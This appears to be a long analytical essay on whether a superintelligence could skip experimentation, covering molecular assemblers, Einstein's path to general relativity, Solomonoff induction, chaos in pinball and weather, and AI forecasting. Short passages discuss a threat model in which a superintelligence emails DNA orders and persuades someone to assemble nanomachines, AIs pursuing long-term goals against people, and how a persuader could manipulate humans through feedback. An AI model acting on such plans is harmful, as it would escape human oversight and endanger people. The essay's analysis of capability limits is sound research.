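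Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought such devices impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley had argued that controlling every atom in a reaction would take many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his machines, like enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, needed no such fingers. Bonds already hold the atoms in a molecule in place.

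Smalley then addressed the comparison with enzymes, writing that known enzymes need water and cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would instead use rigid machinery in a clean space to guide each reaction and keep the wrong molecules apart.

Smalley's best argument, in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but rarely the one you want, because all the atoms involved have to move in the right way. Drexler had said that a designer could choose other conditions or another product whenever a reaction failed. Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

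A factory doesn't need a long list of reactions, though, if it can repeat a few of them in different places. In 2008, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published a set of nine tools for building diamond, with 65 reaction sequences they had studied using DFT. This was a serious theoretical answer to Smalley.

The laboratory work went badly. One proposed tool was meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. Early calculations showed that the pair would bond to the surface readily, but that withdrawing the tool would tend to tear the pair off again. In simulations, a version of the tool containing germanium failed four times out of five. Later simulations were more favourable, but nobody tested the tool. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent about ten months trying to prepare for such experiments and obtained only a few blurred images of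 the diamond surface. The microscope's tip was hard to repair when it lost its shape, and good diamond surfaces were hard to make.

Moriarty's group switched to silicon and flipped pairs of atoms by mechanical force. A team in Osaka had already removed and replaced single silicon atoms this way in 2003. So Smalley was wrong if he meant that machines can never guide reactions by position. But according to Moriarty, by 2023 nobody had used such a microscope to build even a simple three-dimensional structure. Two decades of calculations had not shown that the first serious obstacle would be imaging the surface.

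### Could a superintelligence skip the experiments?

Human failures are weak evidence about what a far more capable designer could do. In 2008, Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence might build molecular machines quickly. It would design proteins, email the DNA sequences to a company that makes them to order, and persuade someone to mix the products. The proteins would form a simple machine that could accept instructions and build better machines. The plan uses laboratories for manufacturing but leaves out the usual years of testing and redesign.

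*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that it is unrealistic to expect nanobots to work on the first attempt. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have thoroughly tested every chip on it. Nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for non-biological molecular machines. The post argues that simulation cannot fill this gap because no computer can simulate large systems from the basic laws of physics, and many practical models rely on measurements of similar systems.

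In a reply to the post, Yudkowsky wrote that this style of argument would also have ruled out AlphaFold. People had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve special cases by choosing proteins that fold predictably. Much weaker systems later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

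This is a fair criticism of the sceptics' record. It supports the first step of his plan better than the later ones, because AlphaFold learned from an archive of measurements, and no such archive exists for machines that nobody has built. His point about special cases is stronger, because protein designers do choose sequences that are easy to predict, although they still expect many designs to fail.

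The same idea applies to chemistry. If a designer uses only reactions in which the barrier to the wanted outcome is 20 kilocalories per mole lower than the barrier to any unwanted one, the wanted reaction should be faster by a factor of about 10^14. If the true difference is 5 kilocalories per mole smaller than calculated, the factor is still about 10^11, so the error hardly matters. One comment on the post quotes Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, which makes this case for engineering in general. Nobody can predict the turbulence inside a water pipe, but the pipe still delivers water. Engineers measure the strength of a particular grade of steel instead of calculating it from basic physics, then design with a margin of safety.

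The steel example supports both sides, because margins make prediction easier but the engineer still needs someone's measurements. The optimists reply that a superintelligence could get more out of existing measurements than people do, by reasoning through far more steps without mistakes, combining weak evidence from thousands of papers, and perhaps finding better approximations to the quantum equations. This is plausible, since human researchers keep finding such approximations. But existing data may fit several models that give different predictions for a new part, and more reasoning cannot then determine which model is right. Some published results are also wrong, and the quickest way to find out which is usually to repeat the experiment.

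A superintelligence could also try many plans at once. Suppose a machine needs 20 untested parts, each with a 70 per cent chance of working. A single design would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of working, but a batch of 1,000 different designs would have a better than even chance of including one that works. This holds only if the designs fail independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken estimate of a force, they may all fail. The designer would do better to base them on different assumptions, and could build experiments into the plan so that early products test the options for later ones. This would save time, but the plan would then involve trial and error.

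Testing parts separately is especially valuable when a machine has many of them. If a machine has 100 parts and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole machine works about once in 38,000 attempts. A designer who can test each part separately, and replace the ones that fail, needs about 111 tests on average. As with the four doors, the attempts add instead of multiplying. Without those tests, each part would need a 99.3 per cent chance of working for the machine to work half the time. Circuit designers have parts that reliable, but nobody can yet make molecular machines from such parts.

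## General relativity: how much evidence and computation a theory needs

General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. It is the standard example of a theory found mainly by thinking about existing data. People who expect a superintelligence to need few experiments often cite it, and some argue that a better mind would have needed far less data than Einstein had. His notebooks and letters survive, so historians can check how much of the work was reasoning from principles and how much was trial and error on paper.

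### Equal fall and the first equations

In 1907, Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time, and found that gravity did not fit into it. Norton (2020) explains in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that in the relativistic theories of gravity Einstein tried, a body's downward acceleration depended on its sideways speed. But physicists had known since Galileo and Newton that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

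Einstein got past this by assuming that a uniform gravitational field is physically the same as steady acceleration in empty space. If someone in a windowless, accelerating rocket lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, as if they had fallen equally fast. This assumption, called the equivalence principle, had led Einstein by 1911 to predict that the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

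Einstein then proceeded by trial and error. In 1912, he published a field equation, a rule for how matter produces gravity, and soon found that it violated conservation of momentum. He fixed this by adding a term, but the equivalence principle then held only in infinitely small regions. Norton argues that ordinary requirements such as conservation of energy and momentum guided Einstein more reliably than his famous principles, and that Einstein gave up parts of those principles when they conflicted with the requirements.

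### The equations Einstein set aside

In 1912, Einstein moved to Zurich and asked Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate, for help with the geometry of curved spaces. Bernhard Riemann had founded this subject in 1854, and later mathematicians had developed it without gravity in mind. In Einstein's new approach, the gravitational field is the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point that determine distances and times there. Newton's theory needs only one number at each point.

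Einstein still needed an equation connecting the metric to matter. The one he finally chose, in modern notation, is

R_μν − ½ g_μν R = κ T_μν.

Here g_μν is the metric, and R_μν and R measure curvature. T_μν is the energy and momentum of matter, and the constant κ sets the strength of gravity.

According to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012), Einstein wrote down an approximate form of this equation in his Zurich notebook about three years before he published it. He also called a closely related candidate the "probable gravitation tensor" there, but he gave up both. Straumann (2011) writes in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* that Einstein missed the final theory "within a hair's breadth".

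Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, trace the mistake to how Einstein used coordinates. To check such an equation against Newton's, a physicist can temporarily choose coordinates that make the unwanted terms vanish. Einstein instead made his choice of coordinates a permanent part of the theory, which removed those terms for good. The shortened equations then failed for a rotating observer, although the full ones would have passed.

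In 1913, Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, known as the *Entwurf* (outline) theory. Einstein tested them on the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun slowly shifts. Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) of this shift per century unexplained. According to the Einstein Papers' *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, the problem had interested him since at least 1907. His first calculation with his friend Michele Besso gave 1,821 arcseconds, and Einstein noted that he had checked it independently. They later found a slip, and the correct figure was about 18. The theory had failed the test, but Einstein kept it for two more years.

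Einstein lost confidence in the theory in autumn 1915. In September, he found that it did not work for rotation, and in October that his argument for the uniqueness of its equations was wrong. He then submitted four papers to the Prussian Academy on successive Thursdays in November. In the first, he returned to the candidate from his notebook. He based the second on a speculative assumption about matter, which he replaced with the missing term in the fourth. In the third, he derived Mercury's 43 arcseconds. He could do this quickly because, as *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes, the method was virtually identical to the one he and Besso had used in 1913.

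| Date | Step | Leap or trial | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Equivalence principle | Leap | Weakened in 1912, restored after 1915 |
| 1912 | Two field equations for unchanging gravity | Trials | Replaced by the 1913 theory |
| 1912 | Gravity as the curved geometry of spacetime | Leap, using existing mathematics | Kept |
| 1912–13 | Near-correct equations in the notebook | Trials | Set aside by mistake |
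| 1913 | *Entwurf* equations | Trial | Gave 18 arcseconds for Mercury; dropped in 1915 |
| November 1915 | Three sets of equations in three weeks | Trials | The last is the modern theory |

In less than four years, Einstein published six different sets of field equations. He needed only paper and time to test each set, because he could check it against conservation laws, Newton's theory and an orbit that astronomers had already measured.

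### The evidence needed to single out a theory

In 1919, the astronomer Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to measure the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the results contradicted his theory. He replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

Yudkowsky defended this reply in a 2007 essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. He measured evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of a set of equally likely hypotheses. Singling out one of N such hypotheses therefore takes log₂ N bits, or about 27 bits for 100 million. With only 20 bits, about a hundred candidates would remain. So if Einstein picked out the right equations from a huge number of possibilities, he must already have had most of the evidence he needed to believe them. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough evidence to notice the theory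 and still too little to trust it.

Hanson objected in a comment that Einstein may have been a "lucky draw". Most theorists who are sure of their theories are wrong. If a hundred physicists each back a different one of the hundred remaining candidates, one of them will be right, with no more evidence than the others. Yudkowsky answers in another essay, *Einstein's Speed*, that Einstein succeeded several times in a row, which luck alone can't explain.

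The history gives Hanson's objection some support. In March 1914, Einstein wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted that the whole of his *Entwurf* theory was correct, whether or not observations of that year's eclipse succeeded. The theory predicted only half the true bending of starlight, but the First World War stopped the expedition that might have revealed the error. Einstein's confidence was therefore a poor guide to how much evidence he had.

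By 1919, Einstein had better evidence. His final theory gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds without any adjustable number. But the match provided only a few bits of evidence (seven, if a wrong theory was equally likely to give any whole number from 0 to 127). The rest had to come from elsewhere, which supports Yudkowsky's main claim in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein learned the general character of physical laws from the known ones and used it to predict the next.

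Norton's account shows how much such knowledge can narrow a search. If the equation must hold in all coordinates, and its curvature side must contain at most second derivatives of the metric, in the simplest way, then that side can only be a combination of R_μν and g_μν R. Conservation of energy and momentum fixes the ratio of their coefficients at −½, and agreement with Newtonian gravity fixes κ. Anyone who had trusted exactly these requirements in 1912 would have had almost nothing left to search. Einstein also trusted some wrong ones, such as his expectation that the theory would make all motion relative.

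*Einstein's Speed* also claims that Einstein reasoned for years without making a mistake that only new experiments could correct, and that he used Mercury only at the end. The first claim is roughly right, since he found his errors by calculation, but the second is wrong. He calculated Mercury's orbit in 1913, and after abandoning the *Entwurf* theory he listed its figure of 18 arcseconds for Mercury among his reasons.

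### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for how well a mind could use evidence is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the early 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from, and works in four steps:

1. List all the programs.
2. Give each program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n), so that each extra bit halves its weight.
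3. Remove every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Predict the next piece of data by a weighted vote among the programs that remain.

Suppose the data are 01010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 20 bits, and one that prints these eight digits followed by zeros might take 30. Both fit, but the first has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing. If any program generates the data, the method's total expected error, even over an endless series of predictions, is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program.

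Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* imagines how close a civilisation of very clever people might come to this ideal. Stars flicker in a code, one bit a second, and take about seven weeks to send a picture of 4.2 million bits. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and then a third. The world's scientists work out that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space. The second picture lets them study how the objects move, and the third lets them study how that motion changes.

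Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration.

The scientists in the story have the advantage of a lifetime in a physical world of their own, and they already know the mathematics and physics that people developed there. A reasoner with only three webcam frames would have to get all its ideas from pure mathematics.

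### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the apple claim is wrong or at least misleading. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but a webcam cannot show this. In titotal's example, the mutual attraction of two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video of the two falling side by side would seem to show that masses do not attract each other. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen body about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture.

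General relativity is even further out of reach. At the Earth's surface, it changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, or about a billionth of a metre for an apple that falls one metre. If the camera covers that metre with 1,000 pixels, the difference is a millionth of a pixel.

Theories much simpler than general relativity fit the frames of a falling apple. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship theory is in effect the equivalence principle, so the video could suggest Einstein's first step. But he used special relativity to get from there to curved spacetime, and special relativity came from a century of experiments on electricity, magnetism and light.

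Three ordinary webcam frames contain about 22 million bits, far more than are needed to write down general relativity. Titotal argues that most of these bits have nothing to do with gravity. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the story, where he noted that redundant or unrelated data add no information. They disagree about how much evidence about physics a picture of an apple contains.

Yudkowsky's defenders look for those traces in the apple's colour, its shadows and the drops of water on its skin. In principle, sunlight contains evidence about atoms, and atoms contain evidence about quantum physics. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, so most of that evidence is lost. Titotal had also deliberately chosen computer graphics for the two example pictures, an apple and some grass, and the programs that made them contained no law of gravity.

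The defenders' better reply is that Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, not believe it. This is true, but it makes the claim hard to test. Solomonoff induction considers every program, so only the weight it gives each one matters. If the program for general relativity is ten bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If it is 100 bits longer, the fraction is about 10^(−30). Nobody has calculated the difference in length between the two programs.

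Some defenders think the difference in complexity between Newton's and Einstein's theories could be small, or even favour Einstein. General relativity fits on one line for anyone who knows curved geometry, and a theory that assumes flat space has to specify that too. Titotal judges simplicity partly by what a programmer would put into a simulation, and nobody would simulate a falling apple with Einstein's equation. The defenders answer that this confuses a short law with a fast calculation. Solomonoff's method counts only the length of a program, so it favours a short program that runs for a billion years over a slightly longer one that takes a second.

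They are right about the method, but that doesn't support the apple claim. The method has to predict pixels, so a program for general relativity must also describe the Earth, the apple, the camera and their positions. A program that moves a red patch down the screen with constant acceleration can leave most of that out. With only three frames, the shorter program should have far more weight. Over years of varied video, the full physical theory would gain weight because it could explain many different scenes with the same few laws.

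### Few bits, many trials

The argument about the apple concerns how much evidence is needed to identify a theory. Finding the theory also takes computation, which grows much faster with the theory's length. Each extra bit in a program's length requires about one more bit of evidence but doubles the number of programs to try. For a theory that takes 300 bits to write down, about 300 bits of well-chosen evidence may be enough, which is less than a line of text. But there are 2^300 programs of that length, or about 2 × 10^90. If general relativity took a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, there would be about 10^2,408 programs of that length.

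| Length of the theory | Evidence needed, at best | Programs of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 27 bits | 27 bits | 134 million |
| 300 bits | 300 bits | 2 × 10^90 |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 8,000 bits | 10^2,408 |

Trying every program of 399 bits would exhaust Lloyd's limit for the universe, even at one operation each. Many programs take far more than one operation, and some run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, so Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, meaning that no computer can carry it out exactly, however fast it is. *That Alien Message* itself describes the ideal as needing infinite computing power. A real superintelligence would have to find good theories without trying them all, just as people do.

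The same gap between evidence and computation appears in a more practical setting. Suppose a law combines five terms out of 1,000 possible ones. Little more than a few dozen well-chosen measurements can be enough to identify the five, although there are about 8 trillion possible sets. *The Existential Theory of Research* (Majumdar, 2026) combines known results about problems of this kind. Finding the smallest set of terms that fits is NP-hard in the worst case, even when the data allow only one answer, but fast methods work when there are enough measurements of the right kind.

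Majumdar also shows how much the choice of representation matters. You can describe a pure musical note with a single number if you use frequencies, but you need thousands if you list the air pressure at each moment. A researcher who chooses the wrong description needs far more data and computation to find the same fact.

In his *Entwurf* theory, Einstein described the gravitational field with one term for how the metric changes from place to place. In November 1915, he replaced it with a sum of three such terms, which mathematicians already used. He called the old choice "a fateful prejudice" and the new one the key to the solution. According to Janssen and Renn, he kept most of the structure he had built around the *Entwurf* equations.

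Riemann and his successors had already built the concepts Einstein needed, each on top of earlier ones. With those concepts, only a few candidate equations were short enough to try, so he never had to search among programs or strings of symbols. Mathematicians had done part of the search decades earlier, for other reasons, and their work also serves all the other mathematics and physics that use the same geometry.

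### Machines that rediscover physical laws

Computer programs can find known laws easily when people supply the right concepts. In the late 1970s, Pat Langley's program BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from a table of the planets' distances from the Sun, D, and their orbital periods, P. It looked for combinations of D and P that stay constant. It tried D/P, then D²/P, then D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Three attempts were enough because people had already reduced the astronomical observations to these two quantities.

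In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues began with less processed data, about 30 years of positions for the Sun, planets and larger moons. They trained a neural network to predict the bodies' accelerations, then searched for a short formula that matched the forces the network had learned, and found Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had built in two of Newton's laws of motion, including the rule that every force has an equal and opposite reaction, so the network had to learn only the force.

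Without such help, accurate prediction may not lead to a law. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions very well, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it briefly to output the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formulas they found were meaningless and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The network seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb that worked for orbits but did not form a theory of gravity.

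This is evidence about only one kind of training. A planet repeats nearly the same ellipse, so a network can predict its path by continuing the curve. In 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues changed how such a network handled positions and errors, and it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on the whole curve and began to represent Newton's forces. The researchers supplied the useful assumption that the next moment depends only on the present state, which they already knew was true of gravity.

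Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct comparison with Einstein, which is to train a model only on text from before about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Michael Hla tried a small version in 2026 with text from before 1900. When he gave the model descriptions of the results of famous experiments, its answers sometimes included the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but he considered the model too small for serious reasoning. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built a model trained on text up to 1913, but for historical research.

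Such tests are hard to run fairly. A misdated book, a modern model that helps with the training, or a researcher's leading questions can give away the answer. Today's largest models also need much more text than exists from before 1911, so a failure might show only that the model was too weak. A success would be more informative, particularly if the researchers also published the wrong theories the model proposed.

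## Weather, pinball and long-range plans: limits that more search does not remove

Einstein could test his theory on Mercury because planets move regularly enough for astronomers to calculate their positions centuries ahead. Other systems obey laws that scientists know equally well, but nobody can predict them far ahead. Many of these systems are chaotic, which means that a small difference in the starting state grows exponentially and soon leads to a very different result.

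Chaos limits information rather than search. A solver with unlimited computing power could follow the equations perfectly from any starting state, but it would not know exactly which state the system is in. If the first measurement has an error e, and errors double every T days, the error after t days is e × 2^(t/T). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, so it lasts for

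t = T × log₂(E/e).

Measuring ten times as accurately therefore adds T × log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every two days, the forecast extends 6.6 days further. The next tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days, and an extra 30 days would require measurements about 33,000 times as accurate.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example with a very simple rule: square the last number and subtract 1.9. If the starting number is off by one ten-billionth, the prediction holds for 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extends this to only 74 steps.

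### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos sets an upper limit on some abilities, however intelligent the agent is. The research group AI Impacts published both this work and the main worked example, Heninger's (2023) *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*.

In the example, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated by gaps L of 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance δ. The ball then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least δ/R, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is off by at least 2Lδ/R, or 5δ.

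The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. A better camera could not extend the prediction much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain when its position is more certain.

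At the same rate, someone who could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. The best measurement that physics allows would add only nine more.

The calculation proves a limit on predicting an idealised ball that nobody touches. The same reasoning can be applied to any system once someone shows that its errors grow this way from microscopic to visible size. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that showing this is difficult for the systems people care about most. For example, single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but nobody knows how much this affects a person's behaviour.

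In a simple chaotic system, a forecaster can often still predict how frequently each kind of event will happen, though not when. In more complicated systems, even those frequencies may change unpredictably.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere seems to have a stricter limit than the pinball formula implies. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to larger scales. Better measurements confine the initial error to smaller features, where it grows faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last.

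The table compares the two kinds of growth. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which each tenfold improvement gains half as much time as the one before.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days if errors always double every two days | Extra days if each tenfold gain is worth half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 times | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 | 11.6 |
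| 1 million times | 39.9 | 13.1 |
| Almost perfect | No fixed limit | 13.3 |

According to *What are the Ultimate Limits for Multi-scale Weather Predictability?*, the best models can usefully predict day-to-day weather outside the tropics about ten days ahead. The ultimate limit is probably about two weeks, close to Lorenz's estimates from the 1960s.

Machine learning has made forecasts within that limit much better and faster. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 306 km on average, compared with 667 km for the main US physics model. They also beat the official human forecasts. The comparison left out the European physics model, which is usually the benchmark. Semafor's *AI weather startup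 outperforms official forecasts* repeats a much larger claim, that one company's five-day forecasts are as accurate as the one-day forecasts of leading physics models. This claim needs independent testing.

Good average scores can hide weaknesses. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* explains that a network trained to minimise its average error tends to blur sharp features such as cold fronts, because a vague forecast is rarely very wrong. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that a leading physics model outperformed networks on record-breaking weather from 2018 to 2020, and that the networks underestimated temperatures in extreme heatwaves, according to GeekWeek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą. Zaskakujące wyniki badań*.

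These networks still learned to forecast from past weather alone, which many experts had thought impossible. One old estimate was that this would need about 10^30 years of records, because the usual method was to search for a past day that closely matched today. The networks instead learned general rules from about 40 years of data.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) think this worked largely because the training data leave out small, fast-changing features. The network learns their average effect on large weather systems without following each one, which is a form of abstraction. They tested four versions of the Pangu-Weather network. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves an hour at a time. The hourly version needs 24 times as many steps to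 cover the same period, so some of the difference may come from accumulated errors.

They found a similar pattern in a simpler simulated system. A network trained on complete data reproduced the fast growth of small errors, but its forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on coarse data. Abstraction can therefore improve a forecast, although the small features it leaves out still affect the real atmosphere.

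### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, another neural network, to forecast 2020 weather after it had happened. For each starting time, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, slightly changed the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

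This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent over 732 starting times. In a smaller set of longer calculations, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least a month, and that small errors may affect them less than Lorenz thought.

Forecasters could not use this method, because it requires data on future weather. The changes may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They defend their result by pointing out that the method behaved consistently across all 732 starting times, and that on average the changes formed a physically plausible pattern, a stronger circulation of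 air in the tropics.

A follow-up made the result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted the network, separately for each of 36 dates. An adjustment with about 90,000 numbers again cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. If changing either the starting conditions or the network gives the same improvement, the improvement does not show which was wrong. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because the method may have fitted each month's particular weather too closely.

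Forecasters can still usefully predict averages for later weeks. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announces experimental machine-learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at this range usually estimate whether a week will be warmer or wetter than normal, rather than whether it will rain on a particular day.

### Long-range plans among people

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly argued that greater intelligence gives less of an advantage in human affairs as plans get longer, because more unforeseen events intervene. An AI might be far better than people at writing a program, but only slightly better at running a company for 20 years. People with AI tools for short tasks could then compete with an AI that had long-term goals of its own.

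They also argued that successful leaders are not usually the most intelligent people. A study of Swedish men by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer gives this some support, since the typical chief executive of a large company had scored higher than about 83 per cent of the population on a test of cognitive ability. But companies choose leaders for many other qualities, and differences among people are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

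In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them using simple software. They think trained people are already close to the limit of how well anyone can predict such events.

But even a small advantage could matter against a rival. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that superintelligent machines would be only slightly better than people at planning, but also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. Similarly, a trader who can predict the market five seconds further ahead than everyone else can make a fortune without being able to predict it a year ahead.

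AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did about as well as its superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

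*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, says such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Reports of betting profits are even weaker evidence. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but that was among the best returns in the market's history, and people who lose money get less attention.

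These results make Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction look less safe, but they do not yet refute it, because that would require AI to do much better than the best human forecasters, not just match them. If human experts are close to the limit, AI forecasters should soon stop improving on questions like these.

An older result suggests that skill can extend forecasts of human events a long way. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In a simple chaotic system, a forecast that stays useful until its initial measurement error has doubled ten times would need an initial error about a trillion times smaller to last five times as long. The superforecasters had no such advantage in data, so they must have made better use of information available to everyone.

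Tournament questions also leave out much of what a planner needs to know, because most are about whether something will happen, not what will happen after each possible action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best people, and they were preparing a better test.

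Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Streets with more fire engines have more fire damage, but sending fewer engines would not reduce the damage. A planner who mistakes such a correlation for a cause can forecast well and still choose the wrong action.

### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any forecast. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, whether the cause is the weather or an open window. An agent that can observe and correct in this way needs to predict only as far as its next correction.

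The same formula for error growth shows why this works. If errors double every T days and the agent reduces them to size e every s days, they never exceed e × 2^(s/T). With a doubling time of two days, daily corrections keep the error below 1.5e. If the agent waits 20 days between corrections, the error reaches 1,024e.

Spacecraft correct their course during long journeys because no launch could be accurate enough over the whole distance. Suppose a craft travels 500 million kilometres in a straight line towards Mars, and its direction is wrong by a thousandth of a degree. It will miss its target by about 8,700 kilometres. If engineers correct its course with the same accuracy when it has 10 million kilometres left, it will miss by only about 175 kilometres.

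An agent can also choose actions whose results are easy to predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim for a ramp that brings it back. They score most of their points while keeping the ball away from the disks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually looks like avoiding unpredictable situations. Heninger's calculation is right, but it is a poor guide to how well someone can play.

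Sometimes an agent can make the system more predictable. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle. Rules and contracts can similarly make people's behavior more predictable. A shop that posts fixed prices, for instance, doesn't have to predict how each customer would bargain.

This also weakens Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that a superintelligence might find people hard to manipulate if chaos in the brain makes their behaviour unpredictable. Someone persuading another person can watch each reaction and adjust the next sentence, so they don't need to predict the whole conversation.

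A plan that relies on feedback can't be completed by thought alone, because each correction depends on a new observation, as in a laboratory experiment. A solver can plan a whole Rubik's Cube solution in advance because it has the exact state and can compute the result of every turn, but a long plan in the real world usually has to leave later steps open.

### Actions that cannot be undone and feedback that comes late

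Corrections help only if the agent can still make them. In 1935, Australian officials released about 2,400 young cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles but spread across northern Australia, and nobody has been able to remove them. A smaller trial might not have helped, because any toads that escaped and bred would have been just as hard to remove.

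Spacecraft face the same problem when they arrive. NASA's engineers corrected the course of the Mars Climate Orbiter several times during its flight in 1999, but their estimate of its path was wrong because one program gave the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in imperial units and another treated the figures as metric. They planned for it to pass 226 km above Mars, but it came within about 57 km and was lost. Feedback did not help enough because the engineers misread it, and they had only one chance to enter orbit.

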